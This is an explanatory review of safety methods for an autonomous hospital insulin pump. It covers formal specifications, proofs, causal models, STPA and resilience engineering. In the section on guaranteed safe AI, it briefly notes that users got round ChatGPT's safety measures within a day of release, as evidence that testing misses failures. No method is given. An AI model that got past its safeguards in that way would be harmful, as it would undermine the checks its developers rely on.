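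SACE covers resilience only briefly, defining it as adapting safely to unplanned events. It gives more detail on robustness, which it defines as delivering correct service in adverse situations that the designers have not specified. Engineers usually achieve robustness through redundancy. Two identical sensors would tend to fail together, so the redundant components have to differ from each other. SACE also suggests an independent monitor that compares the machine's behaviour with set limits while it runs.

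These measures would help the pump with some surprises, but less with those that come from people. A second sensor of a different type might expose a contaminated sample, even if nobody had anticipated the contamination. If a nurse disconnects the feed without recording it, both sensors will correctly show that blood sugar is falling, but not why. The monitor has a similar weakness, because engineers take its limits from the safe operating concept and the hazardous scenarios they have already identified. Hawkins and colleagues regard setting those limits correctly as one of the biggest challenges.

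A factory project offers some evidence that built-in safety rules can work in situations engineers did not analyse. Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues report in *2.6 Handling change during operation* that once they had correctly embedded the rules in a manufacturing robot, it stayed safe even in conditions they had not considered, though it was less efficient when the rules took effect in those conditions. But a factory robot can usually stop, and the worst result is lost production. The insulin pump has no single action that is safe for every patient. Stopping the infusion protects someone whose blood sugar is falling but harms someone whose blood sugar is already high, so even the pump's response to unexpected conditions depends on some information about the context.

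## Formal specifications, proofs and causal models

Under SACE, engineers write requirements as structured sentences and collect evidence, much of it from tests, that the machine meets them. Some researchers think this is too weak for AI that acts without supervision and want the requirements written in mathematics, so that someone can prove the machine meets them.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest case for this view. They argue that testers can always miss a serious failure. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. Test results also depend on conditions staying the same. A million safe miles are good evidence about a self-driving car only until other drivers learn to drive more aggressively around it.

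Their alternative, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what its builders are unsure about.
- The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that other people can check.

For the insulin pump, the world model would be a set of equations describing how insulin, food and illness change blood sugar. Engineers don't need this model to prove a property of the pump's output, such as that the flow rate never exceeds its maximum. A claim that blood sugar stays above 4 mmol/L is about the patient, so its proof needs a model of the patient.

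Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each kind would bring if it worked. The pump examples below are illustrations.

| Level | Kind of specification | What it might mean for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The maker trains the controller on past infusions and checks nothing against a specification |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition | Clinicians watch the pump and score it |
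| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | "Keep blood sugar safe", as a language model understands it |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for a few manageable properties | A formula for the maximum flow rate |
| 4 | Logic with some terms left to neural networks | "If the patient is deteriorating, call the nurse", where a trained network recognises deterioration |
| 5 | Parts that AI writes and people audit | AI drafts formulas for dosing, feeding and handover, and clinicians check each one |
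| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety | Formulas for every way the pump could harm the patient |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Formulas that also settle what to do when a patient refuses treatment |

Engineers already work at level 3. Dalrymple and colleagues say that writing such specifications is routine in automatic control, and they list medical device software among the successes. They expect the work to become much harder in open-ended settings, where a specification has to rely on vague terms such as "harm". An easily measured proxy may track harm well until a capable system starts optimising for the proxy.

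### A pump requirement in temporal logic

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time. The previous section had a requirement that the pump cut the insulin within six minutes of blood sugar falling below 5 mmol/L. If "cut" means "stop", a first attempt at a formula, with time in minutes, is:

□[0,1440] ( g < 5 → ◇[0,6] (u = 0) )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □[0,1440] | At every minute of the next 24 hours |
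| g < 5 | Blood sugar is below 5 mmol/L |
| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be true |
| ◇[0,6] | At one or more moments in the next six minutes |
| u = 0 | The insulin flow rate is zero |

The two time operators follow the definitions in *STL-based Optimization of Biomolecular Neural Networks for Regression and Control* (2025), where "eventually" (◇) requires the condition to hold at only one moment. The formula is therefore wrong, because a pump that paused for one minute in every six would satisfy it and still deliver five-sixths of the insulin. Replacing the right-hand side with ◇[0,6] □[0,15] (u = 0) fixes this by requiring the pump to stop within six minutes and stay off for 15. The English sentence had the same ambiguity, but it was easier to overlook there.

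The corrected formula still takes a good deal for granted:

- **Sensors.** The symbol g stands for the patient's real blood sugar, but the pump has only a reading. If glucose from a drip contaminates the sample, the pump may read 9 when the true level is 4.5, and it will keep running.
- **Nurses.** The symbol u covers insulin from this pump only. It leaves out any dose a nurse injects by hand. The formula also assumes that the nurse loaded the right concentration and has not taken manual control.
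- **Patients.** The formula assumes that 5 mmol/L is the right threshold for everyone, that a 15-minute pause is harmless, and that stopping the infusion is enough, although insulin already in the blood keeps working.

No pump can guarantee the formula with certainty if its sensor is noisy, so engineers may ask for a probability instead. They would put P≥0.999 in front of the formula, meaning that it must hold with a probability of at least 99.9%. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, built a tool that checks such formulas while a system runs. The tool takes each sensor reading, generates many values that the true signal might have had, and counts how many satisfy the formula. To estimate the probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being further out, the number of samples N has to satisfy:

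N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, about 18,400 samples are enough. A 99.9% requirement calls for an error no larger than 0.001, and reaching 0.001 takes about 1.8 million. The larger number only adds computing time. The harder problem is that every sample comes from a noise model fitted to past readings. If those readings included no contaminated samples, the 1.8 million simulated ones will not include any either.

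Requiring a condition to hold "always" can also be stricter than is medically necessary. The international target for people with diabetes is at least 70% of glucose readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10 mmol/L), with tight limits on time below that range. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds operators for the total time a condition holds and applies them to automated insulin delivery over windows of three and six hours.

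### What engineers have proved about pumps and blood sugar

The early work dealt with individual medical devices. *Distributed Real-Time Emulation of Formally-Defined Patterns for Safe Medical Device Control* (2010) cites a 2004 formal analysis of the control system for a resuscitation infusion pump and a 2007 reference model of a pump for patient-controlled painkillers. According to *Model-Driven Development of High-Assurance Active Medical Devices* (2017), the reference model's developers tested it for structural and safety properties, and other groups used formal models to compare pumps or check further properties.

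*Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025) adapts a generic pump model to a real syringe driver, the T34, to look for risks in a design with a small screen and few buttons. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) checks a family of infusion pumps with different optional features together and puts the results into a partial safety case. This work does not need a model of the patient, so the results hold for any patient but do not cover effects on the patient's blood sugar.

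Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, did prove something about blood sugar. Their controller is for people with type 1 diabetes who wear a pump and a glucose sensor. They used the Bergman minimal model, which describes a patient with three quantities: blood glucose, insulin in the blood, and the delayed effect of that insulin. Its equation for glucose is:

dG/dt = −S·G − X·(G + G_b) + D

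G is the difference between the patient's glucose and its resting level G_b, S is the rate at which the body returns to that level unaided, X is the effect of insulin, and D is sugar arriving from food.

The theorem is that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL at all times. The proof shows that glucose can't cross either limit. At the upper limit, the controller commands enough insulin to outweigh the effect of the largest permitted meal, so glucose falls. At the lower limit, it commands none, so the body's own recovery must outweigh the effect of any insulin still active.

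The simulated patient had a resting glucose level of 80 mg/dL, so G is −10 at 70 mg/dL. At the average S of 0.028 per minute, the body then raises glucose by 0.28 mg/dL per minute, while leftover insulin lowers it by 70X mg/dL per minute. Glucose therefore recovers only if X is below 0.28/70, or 0.004 per minute. In a patient who recovers half as fast, X would have to be below 0.002 per minute. The guarantee depends on several such conditions. It also assumes that the patient starts within range, that meals stay below a known size, and that the patient's characteristics and the errors in estimating glucose and insulin stay within known bounds.

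In 300 simulated three-day runs with varied patients and meals, glucose never left the range, but those runs used the same three-quantity model as the proof. As a deliberate stress test, Singh and colleagues then tried the controller on a standard simulator with 13 quantities. With three meals, six virtual patients spent an average of 6.6% of the time above 180 mg/dL, or about 95 minutes a day, so the upper limit did not hold in this more realistic simulation. None went below 70, the limit that matters most for immediate safety.

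The equations assume that insulin enters the blood directly, so they fit an intensive care pump, which delivers it into a vein, better than a wearable pump, which delivers it under the skin. In other respects they fit intensive care less well. Sepsis and steroids can change a patient's response to insulin within hours, so an engineer would need bounds wide enough to cover those changes, and wider bounds make the conditions of the proof harder to satisfy.

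A more modest approach puts simple fixed rules around a controller that nobody can verify. In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026), a language model proposes insulin doses but has no direct access to the pump. A separate layer reduces any dose that would raise the amount of active insulin in the body above a cap. It also blocks all extra doses when glucose is low and falling fast, for example below 100 mg/dL and dropping by more than 2 mg/dL per minute. Engineers can verify these rules without understanding the language model. But the layer has to estimate how much insulin is still active, and in a hospital that estimate would be too low if a nurse had given a dose by hand and not yet recorded it.

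Human actions also complicate control at home. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) notes that control algorithms for automated insulin delivery often depend on manual steps by the patient, such as an extra dose at meals.

### Checking requirements with a causal model

A proof can show that a pump meets its requirements, but not that the list of requirements is complete. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti proposed in 2026 that engineers check the list against a causal model of the environment and the system. Their proposal uses the Structural Causal World Model, which combines logical constraints, probabilities and cause-and-effect links in a form that a machine can check. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) presents the method as a way to close the semantic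 gap between what people intend and what they specify.

A small causal model of the pump might have these links, where each arrow means "affects":

- feed → blood sugar
- insulin rate → blood sugar
- blood sugar → sensor reading → pump's decision
- feed → nurse's entry in the record → pump's decision
- nurse's workload → nurse's entry in the record
- record link → pump's decision
- pump's decision → insulin rate

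To check completeness, the engineer follows every path that ends in dangerously low blood sugar and checks which requirements cover each arrow. Several requirements cover the sensor path, but none cover the path from the feed through the nurse's entry, because the specification doesn't limit how long the record may be wrong after someone stops the feed. The engineer can add a requirement, perhaps that the pump must get confirmation of the feed before raising the rate.

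To check consistency, the engineer looks for requirements that control the same quantity. One requirement freezes the insulin rate when the record link fails, and another stops the insulin when blood sugar drops below 5 mmol/L. Nothing in the model prevents the two triggers from occurring together. If they do, the pump cannot do both, so the engineer has to decide which requirement takes priority.

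The arrows in a causal model must represent causes, not just patterns in data. In hospital records, high insulin rates tend to go with high blood sugar, because nurses raise the rate when sugar is high. A model that has learned only this pattern may predict the records well and still be badly wrong about what happens if the pump raises the rate. Zou (2026) makes this criticism of the models that AI systems now learn from data in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. These models are good at prediction, but safety engineers need to reason about deliberate changes, and the models often leave out the assumptions and operating limits.

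Engineers can use a causal model to find arrows that lack a requirement, but not to find arrows missing from the model itself. If the engineers had never heard that nurses record feeds late, they would have drawn the feed as a direct input to the pump and found no gap. There is also little record of the method being used in health care. Zou and colleagues illustrate it with automated driving, and *Causal models for specifying requirements in industrial ML-based software* (Heyn, Mao and Weiß, 2026) reports a case study from industry.

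### How far a proof carries over to the ward

The main objection to these methods is that a proof holds only for its model. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) formulate safety much as Singh and colleagues' theorem does, requiring that a system that starts in a set of known safe states never act in a way that takes it out of that set. But they argue that nobody can write a complete specification for an open environment.

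Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a pump that acts every five minutes, or 288 times a day, an ε of 1 in 10,000 gives a minimum probability of about 97% for one day and 82% for a week. But the guarantee depends on ε, and there are no data from autonomous pumps on real wards to estimate it from.

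They also reply that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, this would show accurate models are possible. That argument does not apply to an insulin pump, which can kill a patient without being able to carry out complicated plans.

The most persuasive reply from advocates of formal methods is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and in a formal model they are at least written down. An engineer who tests the pump on a quiet ward also makes assumptions about nurses, but may never record them. This is a good reason to build the model but a weaker one to trust the proof, because a written assumption can still be false.

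Dalrymple and colleagues suggest accounting for people by specifying a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them, instead of predicting what each person will do. The pump's engineers might specify that the nurse could respond to an alarm after any delay up to an hour, or not at all. A proof covering all these cases would be useful, but it may not exist, because the pump has no action that is safe for every patient if no nurse comes.

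Dalrymple and colleagues thought that AI might do much of the work of proving, and AI now produces very large machine-checked proofs. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified one of 17 million lines. That leaves the model and the specification as the harder part. Ammann takes much the same view in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, writing that as proving scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The plan therefore includes tools that help people write and audit specifications, and monitors that check whether incoming observations still fit the model.

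The programme, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas that is relevant to medical devices, but it has moved away from devices for now. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the budget at £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple, who has since become technical adviser. Ammann now directs it, and it is due to end in late 2027. ARIA has moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building general proof tools, and has cancelled a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, the category that includes pumps. ARIA says it did so because frontier AI advanced faster than expected, making cybersecurity more urgent.

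Ammann still lists medical-device controllers as a possible application, but ARIA's *Funded projects* shows rolling funding open only for cybersecurity. The programme's closest work to a hospital is on pharmaceutical supply chains, where a team interviewed more than 80 professionals before building its mathematical models.

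## Constraining the interactions of the whole system

A proof about the insulin pump covers the pump and a model of the patient, but not the nurse who stops a feed, goes to help at another bed and records the change twenty minutes later. If the patient's blood sugar then drops too low, an investigator may find that the pump met its specification, the record system was running and the nurse kept to ward policy.

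Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that many modern accidents result from interactions between components that each work as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars on the local ferries, and they blocked the ferries until tow trucks came.

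The Mars Polar Lander was a costlier case. Its legs normally produced false sensor signals as they unfolded, but the software requirements did not include this behaviour. The software interpreted the signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. In both cases, every part did what its designers had built it to do. Leveson concludes that engineers have to specify requirements for each part and also safety constraints, which limit how the parts of a whole system behave towards one another.

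### Safety as a control problem

Leveson introduced the accident model STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) and restated it in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). Older models explain an accident as a chain of failures, so engineers try to make each part more reliable or put barriers between one failure and the next. In STAMP, an accident happens when the controls on a system fail to keep its behaviour within the safety constraints, whether because parts broke or for some other reason.

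The basic unit of the model is a control loop, in which a controller takes control actions that affect a process and receives feedback about what happened. The controller also has a process model, which represents the current state of the process. The pump is a controller, and its process model consists of variables in its software. A nurse, a hospital manager and a regulator are also controllers, and their process models are their beliefs. Leveson stresses that accidents often follow when process models stop matching reality, for instance because feedback is late or missing.

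*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her work to AI and lists four conditions for control. The controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. In the case of the stopped feed, the pump has a goal and can change the insulin rate, but it cannot observe the feed. Its only information about the feed comes from the record, so a better dosing algorithm would not fix the problem.

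Leveson and Thomas define control broadly, including physical interlocks, maintenance procedures, training, insurance, laws and workplace culture. The method can therefore produce constraints on a pharmacy or a manufacturer, whereas the SACE process described earlier produces requirements for one machine.

### Losses, hazards and constraints for the pump

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method that Leveson built on STAMP. Its four steps are to define the purpose of the analysis, draw the control structure, find unsafe control actions, and work out how each could happen. The pump analysis below is an illustration with invented figures.

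Analysts begin with losses, which are outcomes that someone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. Two for the pump are:

- **L-1.** The patient dies or is injured.
- **L-2.** Another patient in the unit is harmed because staff were busy with the pump.

An analyst who looked only at the pump would probably leave out L-2. Next come the hazards, the system states that would lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system's boundary around whatever its designers and operators can influence. Engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, so the hazard is the release of radioactive material and not its arrival in a town. Nobody in the hospital can fully control how sepsis changes a patient's response to insulin, but staff and machines do control how much insulin the patient gets:

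- **H-1.** The patient receives more insulin than their blood sugar and food intake call for. [L-1]
- **H-2.** The patient receives less insulin than they call for. [L-1]
- **H-3.** Insulin treatment takes so much staff time that other patients miss urgent care. [L-2]

Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than seven to ten hazards at this level. They also warn against naming causes, such as a distracted operator or a broken sensor, because an analyst who starts from one cause tends to overlook the others.

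The analyst writes the first safety constraints by reversing each hazard. H-1 becomes "The patient must not receive more insulin than their blood sugar and food intake call for." A second constraint covers the case where prevention fails: "If the patient has received too much insulin, staff must find out and treat it before the patient is injured." Leveson and Thomas intend these constraints to leave out how they will be met, because naming a solution this early can rule out a better one.

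### Who controls what

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, usually as a diagram with the most powerful controllers at the top. In table form, a simple one for the pump might be:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Approves the pump, orders changes or a recall | Safety case, incident reports |
| Manufacturer | Writes the dosing software, sets built-in limits, issues instructions | Pump logs, complaints |
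| Hospital managers | Set staffing, training and record-keeping policy | Audits, incident reports |
| Doctor | Prescribes insulin, feeding and other drugs | Test results, ward rounds, the record |
| Pharmacist | Checks prescriptions, chooses the strength of the insulin solution | The record, questions from nurses |
| Nurse | Loads the syringe, starts and stops feeds, takes over from the pump | The patient, the pump's display and alarms |
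| Pump | Changes the insulin rate | Blood sugar sensor, the record |

The record system makes no decisions, so it is not in the first column. It carries orders down and feedback up, and the doctor, the pharmacist and the pump all rely on it. One late entry can therefore give all three controllers the same incorrect information, with no disagreement between them to reveal the error.

The table also helps the analyst look for missing feedback. Hospital managers set the policy on how quickly nurses must record a stopped feed, but they would learn little from a yearly audit about late entries on a particular night. Leveson adds checks of responsibility, authority and accountability for any human controller. A nurse who must make entries promptly but has to queue for a shared computer has responsibility without authority.

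### The four kinds of unsafe control action

In the third step, the analyst asks when each control action would lead to a hazard. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, and each unsafe action yields a constraint on the controller.

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| A needed action is missing | The doctor stops a steroid, which had been raising the patient's blood sugar, and does not lower the insulin limits [H-1] | The doctor must review the insulin limits whenever a steroid starts or stops |
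| An action causes the hazard | The pump raises the insulin rate after the feed has stopped [H-1] | The pump must not raise the rate on the basis of feeding information more than ten minutes old |
| An action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pharmacy issues a stronger insulin solution before the hospital has updated the pumps [H-1] | The pharmacy must not issue a new strength until every pump in the unit has the new setting |
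| An action stops too soon or goes on too long | The manufacturer stops reviewing pump logs three months after a software update, while nurses are still changing how they use the pump [H-1, H-2, H-3] | The manufacturer must review the logs for as long as any hospital uses that version |

Only one of the four constraints applies to the pump, and the pharmacy's constraint matters as much as any of the others. If the new solution is twice as strong and the pumps still calculate with the old strength, every patient gets double the intended dose, even though the pharmacy filled the syringes correctly and each pump delivered the volume it calculated.

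A constraint on an organisation needs another controller to enforce it. The regulator could make log reviews a condition of approval, but would then need to see the reviews. Otherwise it would believe that someone was watching the pumps, and would get no feedback if this were false.

### From unsafe action to cause

The last step is to write scenarios that explain each unsafe action. For example, the pump might raise the rate after the feed has stopped because the doctor stopped the feed with a spoken order, and doctor and nurse each assumed that the other would record it. The same action could also occur when everyone is on time. Suppose ward policy gives the nurse 20 minutes to make the entry, the record system sends new entries to devices every 15 minutes, and the pump recalculates every 5 minutes. Each meets its own limit, yet the pump may still be dosing for food 40 minutes after the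 feed stopped.

A constraint on the whole chain, such as requiring insulin to reflect a change in feeding within ten minutes, would expose the problem. Improving the pump would not be enough to meet it, because the pump accounts for only 5 of the 40 minutes. The hospital could demand faster entries, which busy nurses may not manage, or it could connect the feeding pump directly to the insulin pump and take the nurse and the record out of the chain.

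Leveson and Thomas also ask for scenarios in which the controller acts safely but the process does not respond as intended. For example, the pump may stop pumping while a kink in the line holds back insulin already pumped. When someone straightens the line, the patient gets that insulin all at once.

The result is a long list of scenarios with no indication of which matter most. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, point out that researchers use STPA to identify but not evaluate risks in systems with AI. They propose multiplying a conventional risk estimate by a score for how well the AI, its operators and the organisation fit together, where 1 is neutral and 2 is the worst. They leave open how to turn training or safety culture into such a score, so for now it would mostly reflect the assessor's opinion. Leveson argues that risk depends on how strong the controls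 are, and that assigning probabilities to software errors and human decisions gives false precision. That may be right, but a hospital that can afford only five changes still has to choose which of sixty scenarios to address.

### A recent application to diagnosis

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to clinical AI. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, analysed software that examines medical images, suggests a diagnosis and explains its suggestion to a clinician. They considered only the interaction between the clinician and the software, excluding faults in the data, algorithm and imaging equipment.

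They started from four losses, including harm to the patient and delayed or wrong treatment, and named five hazards. Reversing these gave five constraints:

- The clinician must not rely too heavily on the software.
- The clinician must avoid "algorithm aversion", which means dismissing the software's advice out of hand.
- The software must explain its outputs clearly and consistently.
- Communication between clinician and software must be clear.
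- The clinician's understanding must match the software's outputs.

They examined five control actions and found 12 ways these could be unsafe, along with 22 scenarios that could lead to them. In one scenario, the clinician misreads a technically correct explanation from the software because it does not fit how the clinician thinks about the case. They condensed the results into six design guidelines and built a prototype screen that follows them. The screen shows the software's confidence, a score for how well different explanation methods agree, and prompts for the clinician to reconsider.

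The first two constraints are weak by the handbook's standards. "Clinician relies too heavily" describes one person's behaviour, much like the distracted operator that Leveson and Thomas class as a cause. A hazard for the whole system might be that a patient with melanoma goes home without treatment. A rule that clinicians must not over-rely on software leaves clinicians to enforce it, and nobody can check whether they have. The guidelines are better in this respect because they bind the designers of the screen, and an inspector can see whether it shows a confidence score.

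The validation tested only one part of the design, the agreement score. Hagiwara and colleagues ran an image classifier on 40 pictures of moles and melanomas and compared explanation methods in pairs. Two methods that highlight the important areas of a picture had an average overlap of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two methods that explain the result through concepts had a higher average similarity of 0.70. Hagiwara and colleagues propose that the clinician look more closely when agreement is 0.4 or less.

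Scores on the first measure averaged 0.13 with little spread, so the great majority of pictures must have scored below 0.4. A warning at that threshold would appear on almost every case, and clinicians would probably learn to ignore it. Hagiwara and colleagues illustrate a helpful warning with a harmless but unusual mole that the software misclassified as melanoma. It scored 0.363, nearly three times the average. No clinicians took part, so the study shows that STPA can generate design rules for clinical AI, but not yet that the rules make diagnosis safer. Hagiwara and colleagues say much the same and plan studies with users.

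### What system safety asks of AI developers

Dobbe (2025) also applies the argument to AI safety research in general. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* responds to the first *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts wrote on the risks of general-purpose AI. Dobbe objects first to the report's definitions. Its glossary defines a system as AI models plus components such as interfaces and filters, which leaves out the people who use it, and defines safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs. An analyst who accepts these definitions excludes user training, staffing and rules of use as remedies.

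Dobbe's second objection is that the experts confuse safety with reliability, meaning how consistently a component does its job. A highly accurate facial recognition system can still help someone persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying can still be safe because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. So a reliable component is neither enough for safety nor always necessary.

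Dobbe also cites Leveson's "curse of flexibility". Programmers face almost none of the physical limits that steel places on a bridge builder, so software grows until nobody understands what it should or should not do. He considers large general-purpose models the extreme case.

He wants developers to set safety goals for the whole system in its context of use and derive the model's requirements from those goals. He also wants them to take responsibility for malfunctions they can foresee, instead of leaving lay users to spot them. He suggests that simpler models will often be better for safety-critical work.

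The criticism of the definitions is sound, but Dobbe's argument does not support his further claim that safe general-purpose AI is an oxymoron. It shows that nobody can call such a model safe without saying where and how people will use it. A hospital could specify this and put limits around the model, as in the study from the previous section in which fixed rules capped the insulin doses that a language model proposed.

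Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, look at the organisations that build AI. Their title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on the car industry. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model tells two groups apart, such as ill and healthy patients. From disasters including Chernobyl, the Challenger shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX, they draw six lessons that they think AI developers have not learned:

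- Organisations misjudge risk, often because no one person has all the information.
- Incentives reward growth and speed over safety.
- Permanent rush uses up safety margins.
- Staff hide bad news.
- Safe components do not add up to a safe system.
- Designers push hard decisions onto operators, who then take the blame.

Kroll and colleagues give two examples from health care. In the first, developers of a US model for finding patients who needed extra care used past spending as a measure of illness. Although the developers were concerned about bias, the model underestimated the needs of Black patients because less was spent on them for equivalent conditions. In the second, a chatbot recommends the wrong medicine, and the nurse who was supposed to check it gets the blame.

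They ask organisations to keep records that trace design decisions to requirements, protect people who report problems, and give internal critics real influence over whether a product is released. They want regulators to step in where safety conflicts with a firm's interests, and researchers to find out whether documentation and audits reduce harm, a question they say few have studied. They cite as a model the "error budget" that some technology companies use. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will accept, and hold back new features once a service exceeds that limit. A hospital could likewise decide in advance how many serious dosing incidents would end the pump's autonomous use.

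The disasters do not show how much each fault raises the risk, because Kroll and colleagues chose cases that ended badly. Plenty of organisations that rush and hide bad news have had no disaster, and estimating the risk would require knowing how many. The fifth lesson does not depend on such counts, because a single accident in which every component worked is enough to prove it.

### When roles and software change

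STPA's main weakness in a hospital is that the analyst has to know who the controllers are. Suppose that six months after the pumps arrive, the unit starts using agency nurses at night, and some have no login for the record system. When they stop a feed, they ask a colleague to record it later. The control structure still shows one nurse with access to the record, so every constraint that relies on prompt entries now rests on a false assumption. A software update can also invalidate the analysis. If a new version raises insulin earlier than the old one did, nurses may mistake a correct dose for a fault and override it.

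Harel (2026) makes this objection in general terms in *STPD*. STPA assumes that engineers can find most hazardous scenarios, and the constraints to prevent them, at design time. Harel argues that this no longer holds where AI components change their behaviour and people in different places understand the situation differently. Kroll and colleagues favour STAMP but ask whether it needs changes for AI that learns its behaviour from examples. They also warn that the more detailed an analysis is, the more easily people will mistake passing it for being safe.

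Harel proposes checking the assumptions while the system runs. Designers define a limited set of scenarios, and the parts of the system must agree on which one applies before they act. For the insulin pump, the scenarios might include "feeding", "feed stopped for a scan" and "nurse in control". If the feeding pump reports that it has stopped while the record still shows it running, the insulin pump detects the problem before blood sugar changes. Harel admits that this makes the analysis much more complex. When the parts cannot agree, the system falls back on conservative actions that are always safe, but the insulin pump has no such action.

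Defenders of STPA reply that it was always meant to be iterative, and Leveson and Thomas expect later steps to reveal hazards missing from the first list. *Beyond Normal Accidents* concedes that analysts usually cannot predict all the scenarios in a complex system, but maintains that they can still prevent whole classes of accident. The direct link between the feeding pump and the insulin pump is an example of such prevention, because it works whether the nurse is late, is busy or has no login.

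For changes after the analysis, Leveson relies on leading indicators, which are signs that risk is rising before anyone is hurt. She observes that most accidents follow a change that breaks an assumption behind the design. Analysts should therefore list the assumptions while they do the STPA, and the organisation should keep checking them. For the pump, the list might include:

| Assumption | Indicator | When to repeat the analysis |
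|---|---|---|
| Nurses record a stopped feed promptly | Gap between the feeding pump's log and the record | More than 1 entry in 20 is over ten minutes late |
| Everyone who changes a feed can use the record | Entries that one person makes for another | Any rise over the previous month |
| Nurses understand the pump's decisions | Overrides that a later review finds unnecessary | The rate doubles after a software update |

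Dobbe's chapter on system safety adds audits, investigations and reporting systems, which work only if staff can report problems without fear of punishment. He cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that systems under pressure to cut costs tend to drift towards higher risk, and that this drift is predictable enough for an organisation to watch for it.

Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Tests had once shown that a reactor's catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid operators used to warm it up. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests. During a restart, the two reacted and gas built up. A protection system closed, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare, but this also trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded. A simple indicator of whether the catalyst had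 changed could have warned the operators.

However, Shell already had procedures for managing change, and staff had not followed them properly. The new catalyst had caused similar incidents at other Shell sites. Another indicator would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Similarly, a monthly report on late entries on the ward is useless if no manager has the time to read it or the money to hire permanent night staff.

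Indicators also cover only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. "Everyone who changes a feed can use the record" is easy to list after the agency nurses have arrived, but before that it might have seemed too obvious to mention. Each new control also makes the system more complex, which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued can make it more dangerous. Kroll and colleagues side with Leveson, who accepts added controls if engineers derive them from an up-to-date model of the system, but prefers to design out the hazard. A prompt that makes the nurse confirm the feed before every increase in insulin satisfies the constraint as written. But if the nurse has two patients and each needs an increase every hour, the prompt interrupts the nurse 24 times in a 12-hour shift, which adds to H-3.

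## Designing for the way people adapt

A nurse who has to confirm the feed 24 times in a shift will soon find a quicker way, perhaps by pressing "yes" without looking. Resilience engineers would first ask what the nurse was coping with, though a manager may call the shortcut a breach of procedure. They doubt that adding constraints to ordinary work can make a hospital safe. They want designers to find out how staff already keep patients safe, and to leave them the means to continue.

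### Safety-I and Safety-II

Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Nancy Leveson edited an early book on resilience engineering in 2006, though Leveson has since sharply criticized how Hollnagel developed the field. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) set out his view for health care in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*. They use "Safety-I" for the familiar approach, in which safety means that as few things as possible go wrong, and investigators find and remove the cause of each failure. In "Safety-II", safety means that as many things as possible go right. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, a Safety-I investigator studies the one failure, while Hollnagel and colleagues would also study what people did in the other 9,999 attempts.

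Their argument starts from the claim that nobody can fully prescribe clinical work. Some public health systems technically have over 2,000 policies, and a guideline on a common complaint such as asthma can be fifty pages long. An emergency doctor who read and applied all of it for every patient would have almost no time left to treat anyone. Staff therefore choose what to apply and adjust it to the patient, the time of day and the people available. Hollnagel (2017) compares this to walking through a crowd, where everyone keeps adjusting to everyone else. The adjustments are approximate because time and information are limited. They usually work but occasionally fail, so a manager who eliminates them to prevent the failures will lose the successes too.

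This matters for an autonomous pump because, according to Hollnagel and colleagues, a machine can run by itself only while its environment is completely specified and nothing varies unexpectedly. In a hospital, people have to absorb the variation the designers left out. Cook, a doctor, calls practitioners the adaptable element of complex systems in *How Complex Systems Fail*. He also warns that new technology meant to remove frequent small failures can introduce rare and much worse ones.

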